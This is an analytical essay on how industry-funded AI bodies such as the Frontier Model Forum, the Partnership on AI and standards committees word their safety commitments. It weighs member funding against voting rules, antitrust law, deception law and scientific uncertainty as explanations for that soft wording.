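# How industry-funded bodies word AI safety commitments, and whether the wording changes what companies do

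## How industry-funded AI bodies are paid for and write their texts

AI safety commitments are published statements in which AI companies say how they will limit the harm their systems could do. A company may promise to test whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, to publish the results, or to hold the model back if the results are bad. Governments write some of the texts behind these promises, and trade associations, non-profit partnerships and technical standards committees write many of the others. Those organisations often get a large part of their money, staff time or votes from the companies whose conduct the texts describe. Such an organisation is called a membership-funded body.

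Critics argue that this dependence produces weak texts that refer to "trust" and "responsible practice" where they could have included a rule or a ban. Defenders answer that cautious wording reflects honest disagreement, legal limits and an early stage of knowledge. The dispute often mixes together whether the wording got weaker, whether the members' money caused that, and whether any company then behaved differently. These questions can have different answers. Drafters sometimes weaken a text because they have learned that a test does not work, and a company can ignore a strict text as well as a vague one.

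### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. It admits only companies that can build or deploy "frontier" models, roughly the most capable general-purpose ones. Confino's *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* described the Forum at the time as a trade organisation, and its headline suggested that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby.

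According to its *Our mission* page, the Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such organisations have no owners to enrich, but they exist to advance their members' common interests and may lobby for them. The Forum states that it does no lobbying. Its first-year tax return is consistent with that, since the lobbying schedule shows at most minor in-house spending. But Mark Fagan, who lectures on public policy at Harvard, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying.

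Membership dues make up almost all of the Frontier Model Forum's income. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, a Form 990 that the data site Siviq publishes a copy of, shows revenue of $2,001,096, of which $2,000,000 was dues. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. (The tax return labels its year 2023, but the $2 million is evidently the same money.) Four member companies had directors on the board in the first year and six in the annual report, so both totals fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company. The real fee schedule may differ, but these are small sums for the members.

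Each voting member appoints one director. The six directors in the annual report work for Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four of them have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. The other two are Amazon's director for AI and machine learning and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. On its tax return, the Forum counts four of its five voting board members as independent. Independence on that form depends mainly on whether the Forum itself pays the director or does business with them, so an employee of a company that funds the Forum can easily qualify.

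In its founding statement, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds. The governance summary on its current website lists an executive director and a board of member representatives, but no advisory board.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Membership* page as it stood in 2024, a company had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support. The page gave no procedure for a member that later stopped meeting these conditions.

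The Frontier Model Forum has a small staff. It hired its executive director in October 2023 and its first other employee in March 2024, so much of the substance of its texts has to come from the member companies' own people, who meet in working groups, sometimes with outside experts. The groups publish issue briefs and technical reports on subjects such as how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. The Forum presents one brief, on what companies should disclose about biological safety tests, as preliminary thinking across its member firms, and another, on thresholds for biological risk, as an account of emerging industry consensus. These texts report and advise, but the members went further in March 2025 and signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

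The Forum also manages a fund for outside research. Its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it would close. The Forum then took over, and in November 2025 awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. So a body that the developers control now funds, among other things, evaluations of their products.

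### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is an older and broader organisation. Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft supported it at the start with multi-year grants. It is a 501(c)(3), the American legal form for charities, so it must serve the public rather than its donors' private interests, and the law limits how much it may lobby. Its more than one hundred partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and UNICEF.

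In its report on 2025, the Partnership on AI said that 53% of its revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy, and that it spent 79% of its budget on programmes, research and policy. The corporate share still makes it a membership-funded body, but it depends on companies much less than the Forum does.

The Partnership on AI's rules are meant to keep corporate funders, who provide half of its money, from influencing the content of its work. According to its *Transparency and Governance* page, primary corporate funding always counts as general operating support, which is legally a gift with no earmark, so a company cannot pay for a particular programme and expect a say in its result. The bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors. Directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide the substance of individual projects. The stated purpose of that rule is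 to protect research even when it goes against the founding companies' profits.

These rules prevent donors from paying for particular wording, but leave them other ways to exert influence. Each for-profit partner contributes annually, so a dissatisfied company can give less the next year or leave. The board also decides on every application to join. Companies and non-profits have equal numbers on the board, so neither group can outvote the other.

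### Standards committees

Companies contribute to technical standards differently, mostly by supplying people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, run another. The European Commission has asked the European committee for harmonised standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to conform with EU law.

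The members of these organisations are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution or Germany's DIN, which pay subscriptions. Sales of the published standards bring in further income. Companies join a national body's committee, often for a fee, and pay the salaries of the engineers and lawyers who sit on it. The national body then nominates some of these employees as experts to the international working group that writes the draft. The experts formally take part in a personal capacity, but in practice the employers that pay for their travel and working hours decide who has time to attend.

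Standards committees draft by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. The vote need not be unanimous. At ISO, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. No single company has a veto, but the committee has to try to reconcile objections, and someone who keeps objecting can delay a clause for a long time.

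One way to settle such an argument is to change a verb. Standards writers use "shall" only for requirements and "should" only for recommendations. To claim conformity, a company must meet every requirement that applies to it, but it can skip recommendations. If "the developer shall test the system before release" becomes "the developer should test the system before release", a reader may hardly notice, but the developer can then skip the test and still claim conformity.

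### Other groups, and a planned authority

Several other bodies fall between these models. MLCommons, which the Forum named at its founding as a related effort, is a consortium of companies and academics that publishes performance and safety benchmarks. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal were the leading sponsors of the Coalition for Secure AI when it started in July 2024 under OASIS, an established software standards organisation. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with universities and smaller firms, largely to promote open development. Ministries guided the creation of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in 2017, and a research institute under the industry ministry runs its secretariat, so a company that disagrees with a text there has to deal with the state as well as its competitors.

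The most ambitious body is still a proposal. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies plan to create a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but the companies have not set out its enforcement powers.

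That gap matters more than the resemblance to FINRA, which is supervised by a US government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and which brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. The companies first wanted federal oversight, Stan reports, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that the working group has not decided who may join or whether the authority would run tests itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations.

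Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whose July 2026 proposal started the discussion, wrote that testing needs expensive talent and computing power, so funding would have to be substantial and would likely come mostly from companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also reports the main objection from within the industry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Company influence does not always make a text more lenient, since a smaller rival's worry is that the rules will be too strict, or at least strict in the wrong places.

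### Measuring the strength of a sentence

Political scientists developed a scale for treaties that is also useful for comparing texts from such different bodies. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three properties of a rule. Obligation is how strongly the rule binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply it, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each property can vary without the others.

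Take an invented company that wants to say something about testing its models. It has at least four ways to do so.

| Wording | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We value safety." | None; it states an attitude | None | None |
| "We aim to test our most capable models for serious risks before release, where appropriate." | Weak; "aim to" and "where appropriate" both leave a way out | Low; "most capable" and "serious" have no definition | None; the company judges itself |
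| "Before releasing any new model we will run the biological weapons test in Annex A and publish the score." | Firmer; "will", with no exceptions | High | Low; outsiders can read the score but decide nothing |
| "From 1 March 2027 we will release no new model until a laboratory chosen by the regulator has run the Annex A test and certified a score below 20%." | Firm, and dated | High | High; an outsider can stop the release |

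The treaty scale needs one adjustment for company pledges. Abbott and colleagues count an obligation only where it is backed by law, so nearly every voluntary pledge ranks near the bottom. When rating a pledge's obligation, it therefore helps to ask both how far the words commit the company and whether a statute, a contract or a condition of membership gives anybody a remedy if the company breaks its word. The third sentence in the table has strong wording but may offer only a weak remedy.

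Abbott and colleagues rate technical standards low on obligation, high on precision and low on delegation. Obligation is low even when a standard is full of "shall", because nobody has to adopt it. If a law or a large customer demands conformity, the obligation rises although the wording stays the same.

The second sentence uses devices familiar to treaty drafters. Abbott and colleagues describe contingent obligations, such as those in the UN climate convention, under which countries must act only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. They also describe escape clauses, which let a party withdraw in special conditions, and hortatory duties, which only require a party to "endeavor" to do something. The phrase "where appropriate" makes an obligation contingent. A company could add an escape clause by reserving the right to skip the test if a competitor releases a similar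 model first.

Vague wording can still be binding if an independent body interprets it. American antitrust law forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and this general phrase works because courts have spent more than a century deciding what it covers. Without such an institution, Abbott and colleagues point out, the actors a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. A promise to take "reasonable care" therefore binds a company fairly tightly if a judge decides what is reasonable, but only weakly if the company alone decides.

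Companies can also be checked by an outside body without delegating authority to it. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute's staff wrote that they were not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wanted to contribute to standards and best practice. Bodies that companies do not fund therefore also use mild wording.

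The nearest real counterpart to the fourth sentence is a recent agreement on external audits. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that a White House task force has set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, and that the companies have agreed. But the companies do the hiring, and how much the arrangement delegates depends on whether an auditor can do more about a bad finding than report it.

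As its authors acknowledge, the scale doesn't measure how demanding a rule is or whether anyone obeys it. If every model already scores 3% on the Annex A test, a 20% limit backed by a regulator's laboratory is strong on all three dimensions but constrains nobody. Abbott and colleagues give an everyday example, in which a "drive slowly" sign may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if people on that road normally drive at 50.

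### Softened compared with what?

Softening means a change that makes a text less binding, less precise or harder for outsiders to check than a named baseline. The baseline needs naming because people who argue about AI texts often have different comparisons in mind without saying so. Four baselines are in common use, and the second sentence in the table, which begins "We aim to test", compares differently with each.

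- An earlier draft of the same text. If the draft had "we will test" and the final version has "we aim to test", somebody weakened it. This is the most direct evidence of a retreat, but drafts often stay private, and an opening draft may have been a bargaining position that nobody expected to survive.
- A rival proposal. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a bill by the US senator Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Next to that, "we aim to test" is very soft. The comparison shows the distance between two camps, though, and a wide distance does not prove that anyone gave ground.
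- The law. Where no statute requires testing, the sentence adds a little to what the company already owes. Where one does, the sentence promises less than the company must do anyway.
- What companies already do. If every developer tests its models as a matter of routine, the sentence asks for nothing new, and a stricter verb would not have changed that.

The same words can therefore count as a retreat, a small advance or an irrelevance, depending on what they are compared with, and a critic and a defender may both be right. For example, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on security practices in July 2024 to give a baseline understanding of how firms were protecting their frontier models. A critic who wanted mandatory security rules would call it soft. Compared with the companies' own practice, it can hardly be softer or harder, because it describes that practice. It could change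 the conduct only of a firm that had been doing less.

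## Why member funding might soften a text, and why it might not

The Frontier Model Forum's security brief describes what its members already do. Member funding may explain this modest aim, but legal caution, limited knowledge or honest disagreement could have produced the same brief. Critics describe several ways that dues, votes and borrowed staff could weaken a text. Each should leave different evidence, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

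### Members can leave

A company that dislikes a draft can resign and stop paying dues. How serious this threat is depends on the body's budget. If six members of the Frontier Model Forum pay equal dues, one resignation costs the Forum about a sixth of its income, and the company saves an amount it would hardly notice. The Partnership on AI has philanthropic money and many more payers, so a resignation hurts it less.

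The company need not carry out the threat, or even make it. Staff who know which member would leave over a clause can omit it from the first draft, and no email will record the decision. This makes the influence hard to observe directly. But if funding does soften wording, clauses should weaken more often after a large funder objects than after a small one does, and a body with few funders should write softer texts than a body with many, on the same subject and at about the same time.

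A company that resigns over a safety clause risks bad press and loses its vote on the next text. Its threat to leave is most credible when it can go quietly or when a friendlier organisation is ready to admit it.

### The most reluctant member

When a text needs consensus, the least willing member has a great deal of control over it. In an invented example, five companies vote on a text whose strength is rated from 0 (no text at all) to 10. Each company will accept any text up to its own ceiling and vote against anything stronger. The ceilings are 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9.

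Suppose five companies will accept texts with strengths of up to 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9. If all five must agree, the strongest text that can pass has a strength of 2. If a simple majority is enough, the limit is 6, because three companies will accept that text. ISO's voting rule would require four of the five companies, which gives a limit of 4. These results change when a company leaves.

| Rule | All five vote | The laxest company (2) leaves | The strictest company (9) leaves |
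|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| ISO's voting rule | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Simple majority | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Under unanimity, the text doubles in strength if the laxest company leaves and stays the same if the strictest leaves. Under majority rule, the text stays the same if the laxest company leaves but falls from 6 to 4 if the strictest leaves, because a majority of the remaining four companies still needs three votes.

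Under majority rule, the possibility that companies will resign can move the text back towards the one unanimity would produce. Suppose that each of the five companies pays $500,000 a year and would resign rather than accept a text above its ceiling. A text of 6 then drives out two companies and cuts the body's annual fees from $2.5 million to $1.5 million. A text of 4 drives out one, and a text of 2 keeps all five. A director who worries about next year's salaries may steer towards 4 or 2 even though a majority would vote for 6. A director who thinks only of safety may do the same to keep every developer in the body.

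A consensus rule would have much the same effect without any dues. If a foundation paid the whole budget, unanimity among these five companies would still produce a text of 2. A text that is only as strict as the laxest member will accept is therefore evidence about the voting rule, but weak evidence about funding.

A company may accept stricter terms in a joint text than it would adopt alone. One that tests its models for two weeks, for fear that a rival will release first, might agree to six weeks if the rival did the same. A unanimous text could then require members to change what they do, which would be impossible if each accepted only what it already did. In such cases the interests of the members and the public overlap, because a joint promise can lead to longer testing than separate promises would.

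### Who drafts and who joins

If the company with a ceiling of 4 writes the first draft, it proposes a text of 4. The three stricter companies prefer that to nothing, so it passes by four votes to one. If the company with a ceiling of 9 writes the draft instead, it can propose 6 and win by three votes to two. The companies' preferences are the same in both cases, so the two-point difference comes from who writes the draft.

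A company that arrives with a finished internal policy also has an advantage in drafting, because it saves the other members weeks of work. That help matters most to a body with few staff of its own, such as the Frontier Model Forum. If this happens, the definitions, thresholds and even the order of topics in the final text should match a policy that one member wrote earlier, and that member should have little to change afterwards.

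A text that resembles its members' existing practices isn't necessarily weak, because a strict company can write rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Cohere's Aidan Gomez fears something close to this from the proposed Standards Authority.

Adverse selection can affect who joins. The term comes from insurance, where the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy. Membership of a safety body works as a badge, which is worth most to a company with a poor reputation and demands almost nothing of that company if nobody checks members' conduct. The company with a ceiling of 9 gains little from the badge, while its good reputation benefits the other members. If it leaves for this reason, a majority text drops from 6 to 4, so membership demands even less of the next weak company.

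This account predicts that companies that join have worse records beforehand than similar companies that stay out, and that the strictest members leave first. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) reports one departure that fits. Access Now, a human rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020. It said that civil society's role there was shrinking and that it had found no sign of the Partnership changing its member companies' attitudes. This is a single case, and Access Now is a non-profit, whereas the prediction is about strict companies leaving lax ones.

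Entry conditions such as those of the Frontier Model Forum counter adverse selection, at least when a company joins. Journalists and governments also watch the few frontier developers closely, so one with weak safety practices can hardly use membership to hide them. Adverse selection is more plausible in a coalition with a hundred partners.

### Adopting a rule without following it

In their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt departments, plans and procedures partly because the people around them regard these as signs of a proper organisation. This earns them legitimacy, which brings money and helps them survive. But the official procedures often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. An organisation can do this without anyone lying, by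 stating its goals vaguely, discouraging close inspection and assuming that its staff are acting in good faith.

An AI company can do the same with a safety framework, a responsible AI officer and a membership certificate. Decoupling is a problem for anyone who judges texts by their verbs, because a company that expects no inspection has little reason to bargain over "shall" and "should". It can sign a strict text and carry on as before. Decoupling therefore predicts that texts will be weak mainly in their clauses on checking compliance. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, obligation may be high while delegation stays near zero. Decoupling also predicts that companies under strict texts will behave much like companies under lenient ones.

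Green quotes a similar description of professional ethics codes as "extremely important as claims but extremely vague as rules". On this view, the vagueness is part of the decoupling, since a company can hardly break a rule that nobody can apply.

### The ethics-washing critique

Critics of corporate AI ethics add a motive to these mechanisms, the wish to avoid regulation. In a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Ben Wagner argued that ethics had become the easy option for governments and companies that could not or would not regulate. He still accepted ethical frameworks, but set minimum conditions for taking one seriously. Outsiders should take part early and regularly, and an independent body should provide oversight. The organisation should explain its decisions openly and justify its choice of values. The framework should not replace human rights, and it should state what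 happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. By these standards, even a firmly worded text can fail if only its signatories can interpret it.

Green defines ethics-washing as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. He cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, of which two appeared in 2014 and 16 in 2018. They mostly agree on fairness, privacy and transparency, because principles that general leave little to disagree about. Companies' ethics boards usually cannot veto a project. He also argues that the codes focus on how engineers should build a system and neglect whether anyone should build it, or who gets to decide.

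Green's evidence of motive comes from an ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley, which found that people at industry events routinely presented ethics as self-regulation that would hold off the government. He also cites insiders. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former MIT researcher, wrote that corporate "ethical AI" served to avoid enforceable limits, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger said that industry representatives had removed the red lines from a set of European guidelines.

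His examples of conduct are less clear-cut. Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after employees protested. It then published AI principles in 2018, and a few years later it pursued defence contracts aggressively. The principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance but expressly allowed other military work, so the later contracts did not necessarily break them. Microsoft promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would endanger democratic freedoms, then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose technology supported surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft sold its stake in 2020 after an outside audit. The promise did not prevent the investment, but critics could judge the company by it.

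Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, accepts much of the critique but warns against overdoing it. Her article in the special issue that Green and Pham (2021) introduced in *Technology Ethics in Action* looks for a middle ground between "ethics-washing" and what she calls "ethics-bashing", the habit of dismissing ethics because companies misuse it. Bietti argues that both sides reduce ethics to boards, codes and slogans. A critic who says a company should have accepted a red line is also making a moral argument.

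*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) extends the critique from principles to technical tools. It borrows a distinction from Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing networks between two ways a company can reduce the burden of a law. In avoidance, the company puts its conduct outside an existing rule or makes violations harder to detect. In change, it influences the rules themselves, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that safety evaluations can help companies change the rules. In their account, companies present evaluations as a rigorous but young science. This encourages voluntary "if-then" commitments, where a company promises a specific safeguard if a test finds a specific danger. It also establishes the industry as the authority on what counts as dangerous.

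Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave the "nascency" of evaluation science as a reason against prescriptive legislation when California was considering a safety bill in 2024. OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that public effort should go into maturing "nascent" evaluation practices. Yew and Judge's claim is about the effect of the evaluations, and it can be true even if the tests are useful and nobody designed them as a trick.

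That makes the argument harder to refute, but also harder to use against a particular text. If the tests are too immature for a statute, one might ask why a company can rely on them to declare its own model safe. The usual answer is that a company can revise its policy in a week, while a legislature may need years. That is a fair reason for flexible rules, but a weaker one for having no outside check.

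Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, dismisses both sides of this argument. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that she called big tech's attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure".

### Antitrust law and joint promises

Antitrust law, rather than dues, may explain much of the soft wording. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American ban on agreements in restraint of trade, also covers promises that competitors make to one another about safety. Courts condemn the most obvious restraints, such as price-fixing, without considering justifications. They judge most others, including most technical standards, by a "rule of reason", which weighs the effects on competition. Five rivals that promise one another to hold back dangerous models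 may have agreed to limit output, whereas a company that decides alone to hold one back has made no agreement.

In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering endangers the public, but the Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a group of competitors to argue that competition itself is bad for the public. The code was vulnerable because its wording was firm and precise. Advice to consider quality as well as price would have given the government much less to attack.

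AI companies now face a similar claim. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint quotes the companies' public statements and uses no leaked documents. On 12 September Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and saying that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and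 the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

These are allegations, and a court may throw them out. But a company lawyer who reads them has good reason to replace "we agree to" with "members may wish to consider" in the next joint statement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to what the complaint calls "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite a July 2026 statement, signed by senior employees of several laboratories, that acknowledged intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. That pressure is why a joint promise could do more good than separate ones, but the plaintiffs use it as evidence of a conspiracy.

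Officials in Washington have shown little interest in solving the problem. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for regulation, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and named no company. By October, the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

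Antitrust specialists think the law is a smaller obstacle to joint safety work than the companies suggest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects experts' answers to a question about safety agreements. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance. Several pointed to the existing business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One contributor conceded that the lack of an exemption might deter companies from useful cooperation. Another recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that the companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the waiver debate implies.

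Antitrust concerns can explain soft joint wording about pace, release dates or withholding products. They explain much less about a promise to report accidents or to let an outside laboratory run a test, and they cannot explain vagueness in a pledge that a company makes alone. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball, a policy analyst, offers a reason why they used the Forum for it. He writes that rivals who exchange technical information directly risk an antitrust investigation, so they need an intermediary they all trust. On this view, a member-funded body makes some firm commitments possible.

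### A precise promise can be a false one

American law also gives each company its own reason to hedge. The FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including Facebook. Roughly, a company deceives when it makes a claim that would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to a purchase. "We value safety" is too vague to be false, but "Before releasing any new model we will run the Annex A test and publish the score" becomes false if the company releases even one model without publishing its score.

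Consumers can also sue over misleading advertising. According to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*, a federal magistrate judge in California narrowed a proposed class action over how much usage Anthropic's most expensive subscriptions offered, but found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let the case continue. No court has yet had to decide whether a broken AI safety pledge deceives customers.

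Deception law punishes a company that promises much and delivers most of it, but not one that promises nothing. Lawyers know this, and writing "aim to" is an easy way to reduce the risk. We should therefore expect companies to hedge most about the future and speak more plainly about the past, since describing a test already run carries less risk than promising to run one. We should also expect the strongest hedging in statements about a company's own conduct. When a trade association recommends a practice to its members, it makes no claim about what any of them does, so fear of deception suits gives it little reason to weaken the recommendation.

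The same law is also useful to critics. If a company makes a precise public promise, the FTC can enforce it, even though the pledge is voluntary and its text includes no remedy.

### When nobody knows the right rule

Defenders of soft wording often point to the state of the science. Ball notes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and that developers update their models almost weekly. He cites several laws and proposals as examples of precise rules that went wrong. They identified dangerous models by characteristics such as the amount of computation used in training. Developers then learned to get large gains from a later training stage, which produced the "reasoning" models, and many of the thresholds would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier.

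Precision does not always make a text stronger. A company bound by such a number could have skipped its tests and still complied. The vaguer phrase "our most capable models" would have covered the new systems, if someone other than the company had decided what it meant.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that technology-specific rules tend to commit to answers before the questions are well understood, and that general law on fraud, contracts and injury can handle most of the problems. He is arguing against new statutes, but his argument also applies to detailed industry standards.

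Scientific uncertainty doesn't justify every kind of soft wording. A company can promise to publish a test result, report an accident within 72 hours or let an outsider repeat the test without knowing the right threshold for biological risk. If uncertainty is the cause, we should expect texts to be tentative about numbers but firm about procedure, and to become firmer as the tests improve. We should also expect bodies without company funding to be tentative in the same places. The mild wording of the UK's AI Security Institute fits that last prediction, but the institute's lack of legal power may explain it equally well.

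### Members who want a stricter text

Companies can share a reputation. If the public blames the whole industry for one developer's accident, careful companies suffer for a careless one's mistakes. They then have a reason to teach it their testing methods, press it in private to improve and perhaps threaten it with expulsion. Chemical manufacturers and American nuclear operators set up safety bodies partly for this reason. In such cases, the members themselves demand strictness, and their dues pay for supervision.

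If that works, the text should require more than the weakest member was already doing, and some members should face consequences for falling short. The incentive weakens when customers can tell the companies apart, because a rival's accident may then send customers to its competitors. The incentive also depends on members learning about each other's failures, which is often impossible in AI because much of the relevant conduct happens inside the company before release.

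### Regulators can be captured too

Ball objects to comparing a membership-funded body with a public regulator that works as intended, as critics usually do. Regulated companies often shape public rules in their own interest, without corruption, because regulators depend on them for expertise. Dickinson cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 conclusion that industries generally acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. Ball adds that hospitals, lawyers, schools and media companies would lobby too, because they have reasons to slow down products that compete with them, and a single powerful regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. Legislatures also underfund agencies, he says, citing the bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips, which had outdated computer systems despite bipartisan support.

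Ball proposes private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. A developer that chose to join one and meet a higher standard of care would gain protection from liability lawsuits when customers misuse its models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. The idea comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), which argues that public regulation moves much more slowly than AI.

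However, competition between regulators brings back the first mechanism in this section, because a developer that can choose its certifier can leave a strict one. Ball acknowledges the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives in regulatory markets, warns that some incentives will not attract high-quality private regulators. Much depends on whether the government would withdraw its authorisation from a lenient body. The Frontier Model Forum needs no such authorisation, which is the main difference between it and Ball's scheme.

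The capture argument changes the baseline for judging a member-funded text, but it does not show that the text is strong. If a public agency would have written something equally weak, member funding did the public little harm. Ball supported the argument partly by claiming in 2025 that technology companies had rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, but by the following autumn the administration was accusing AI companies of doing that.

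### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations predict a soft text, so softness alone is not enough to tell them apart. They differ on where the soft wording appears, when it is added and who wanted it.

- If funding softens texts, a company-funded body should write more weakly than an independently funded one on the same subject and with the same evidence. If poor knowledge is the cause, both should hedge in the same places.
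- If antitrust law is responsible, companies should be vague together about pace and release dates, and firmer on those subjects in their separate pledges. Vagueness in both points to reluctance, or to fear of deception suits.
- A clause that weakens after a test fails or new data arrive suggests learning, and the same process should strengthen other clauses. A clause that weakens after a large payer objects, with no new evidence, suggests funding.
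- Uncertainty should leave thresholds open and leave duties to publish and report intact. If those duties disappear while the promises about good intentions stay, the drafters were probably protecting members from inspection.
- Honest disagreement should divide companies from one another and non-profits from one another. If objections line up with the cost of complying, interests are the better explanation.
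- If the laxest member resigns and the next text is stronger, the voting rule was holding it back. If the text weakens when a foundation's grant ends and company dues replace it, with the same people voting, the money did.

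## What the words "trust", "responsible" and "safety" do in AI documents

If company money softens the wording of AI documents, those written by companies should differ consistently from those written by governments and non-profits. Researchers have collected dozens of AI ethics documents, and some have looked for such differences.

### Counting principles

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), which they found by searching the web for guidelines in five languages. Companies had written 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. They coded each text by hand and grouped the codes under eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Responsibility appeared in 60 and trust in 28. These figures overstate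 the agreement, because the documents differed on what the same principle meant and who should act on it.

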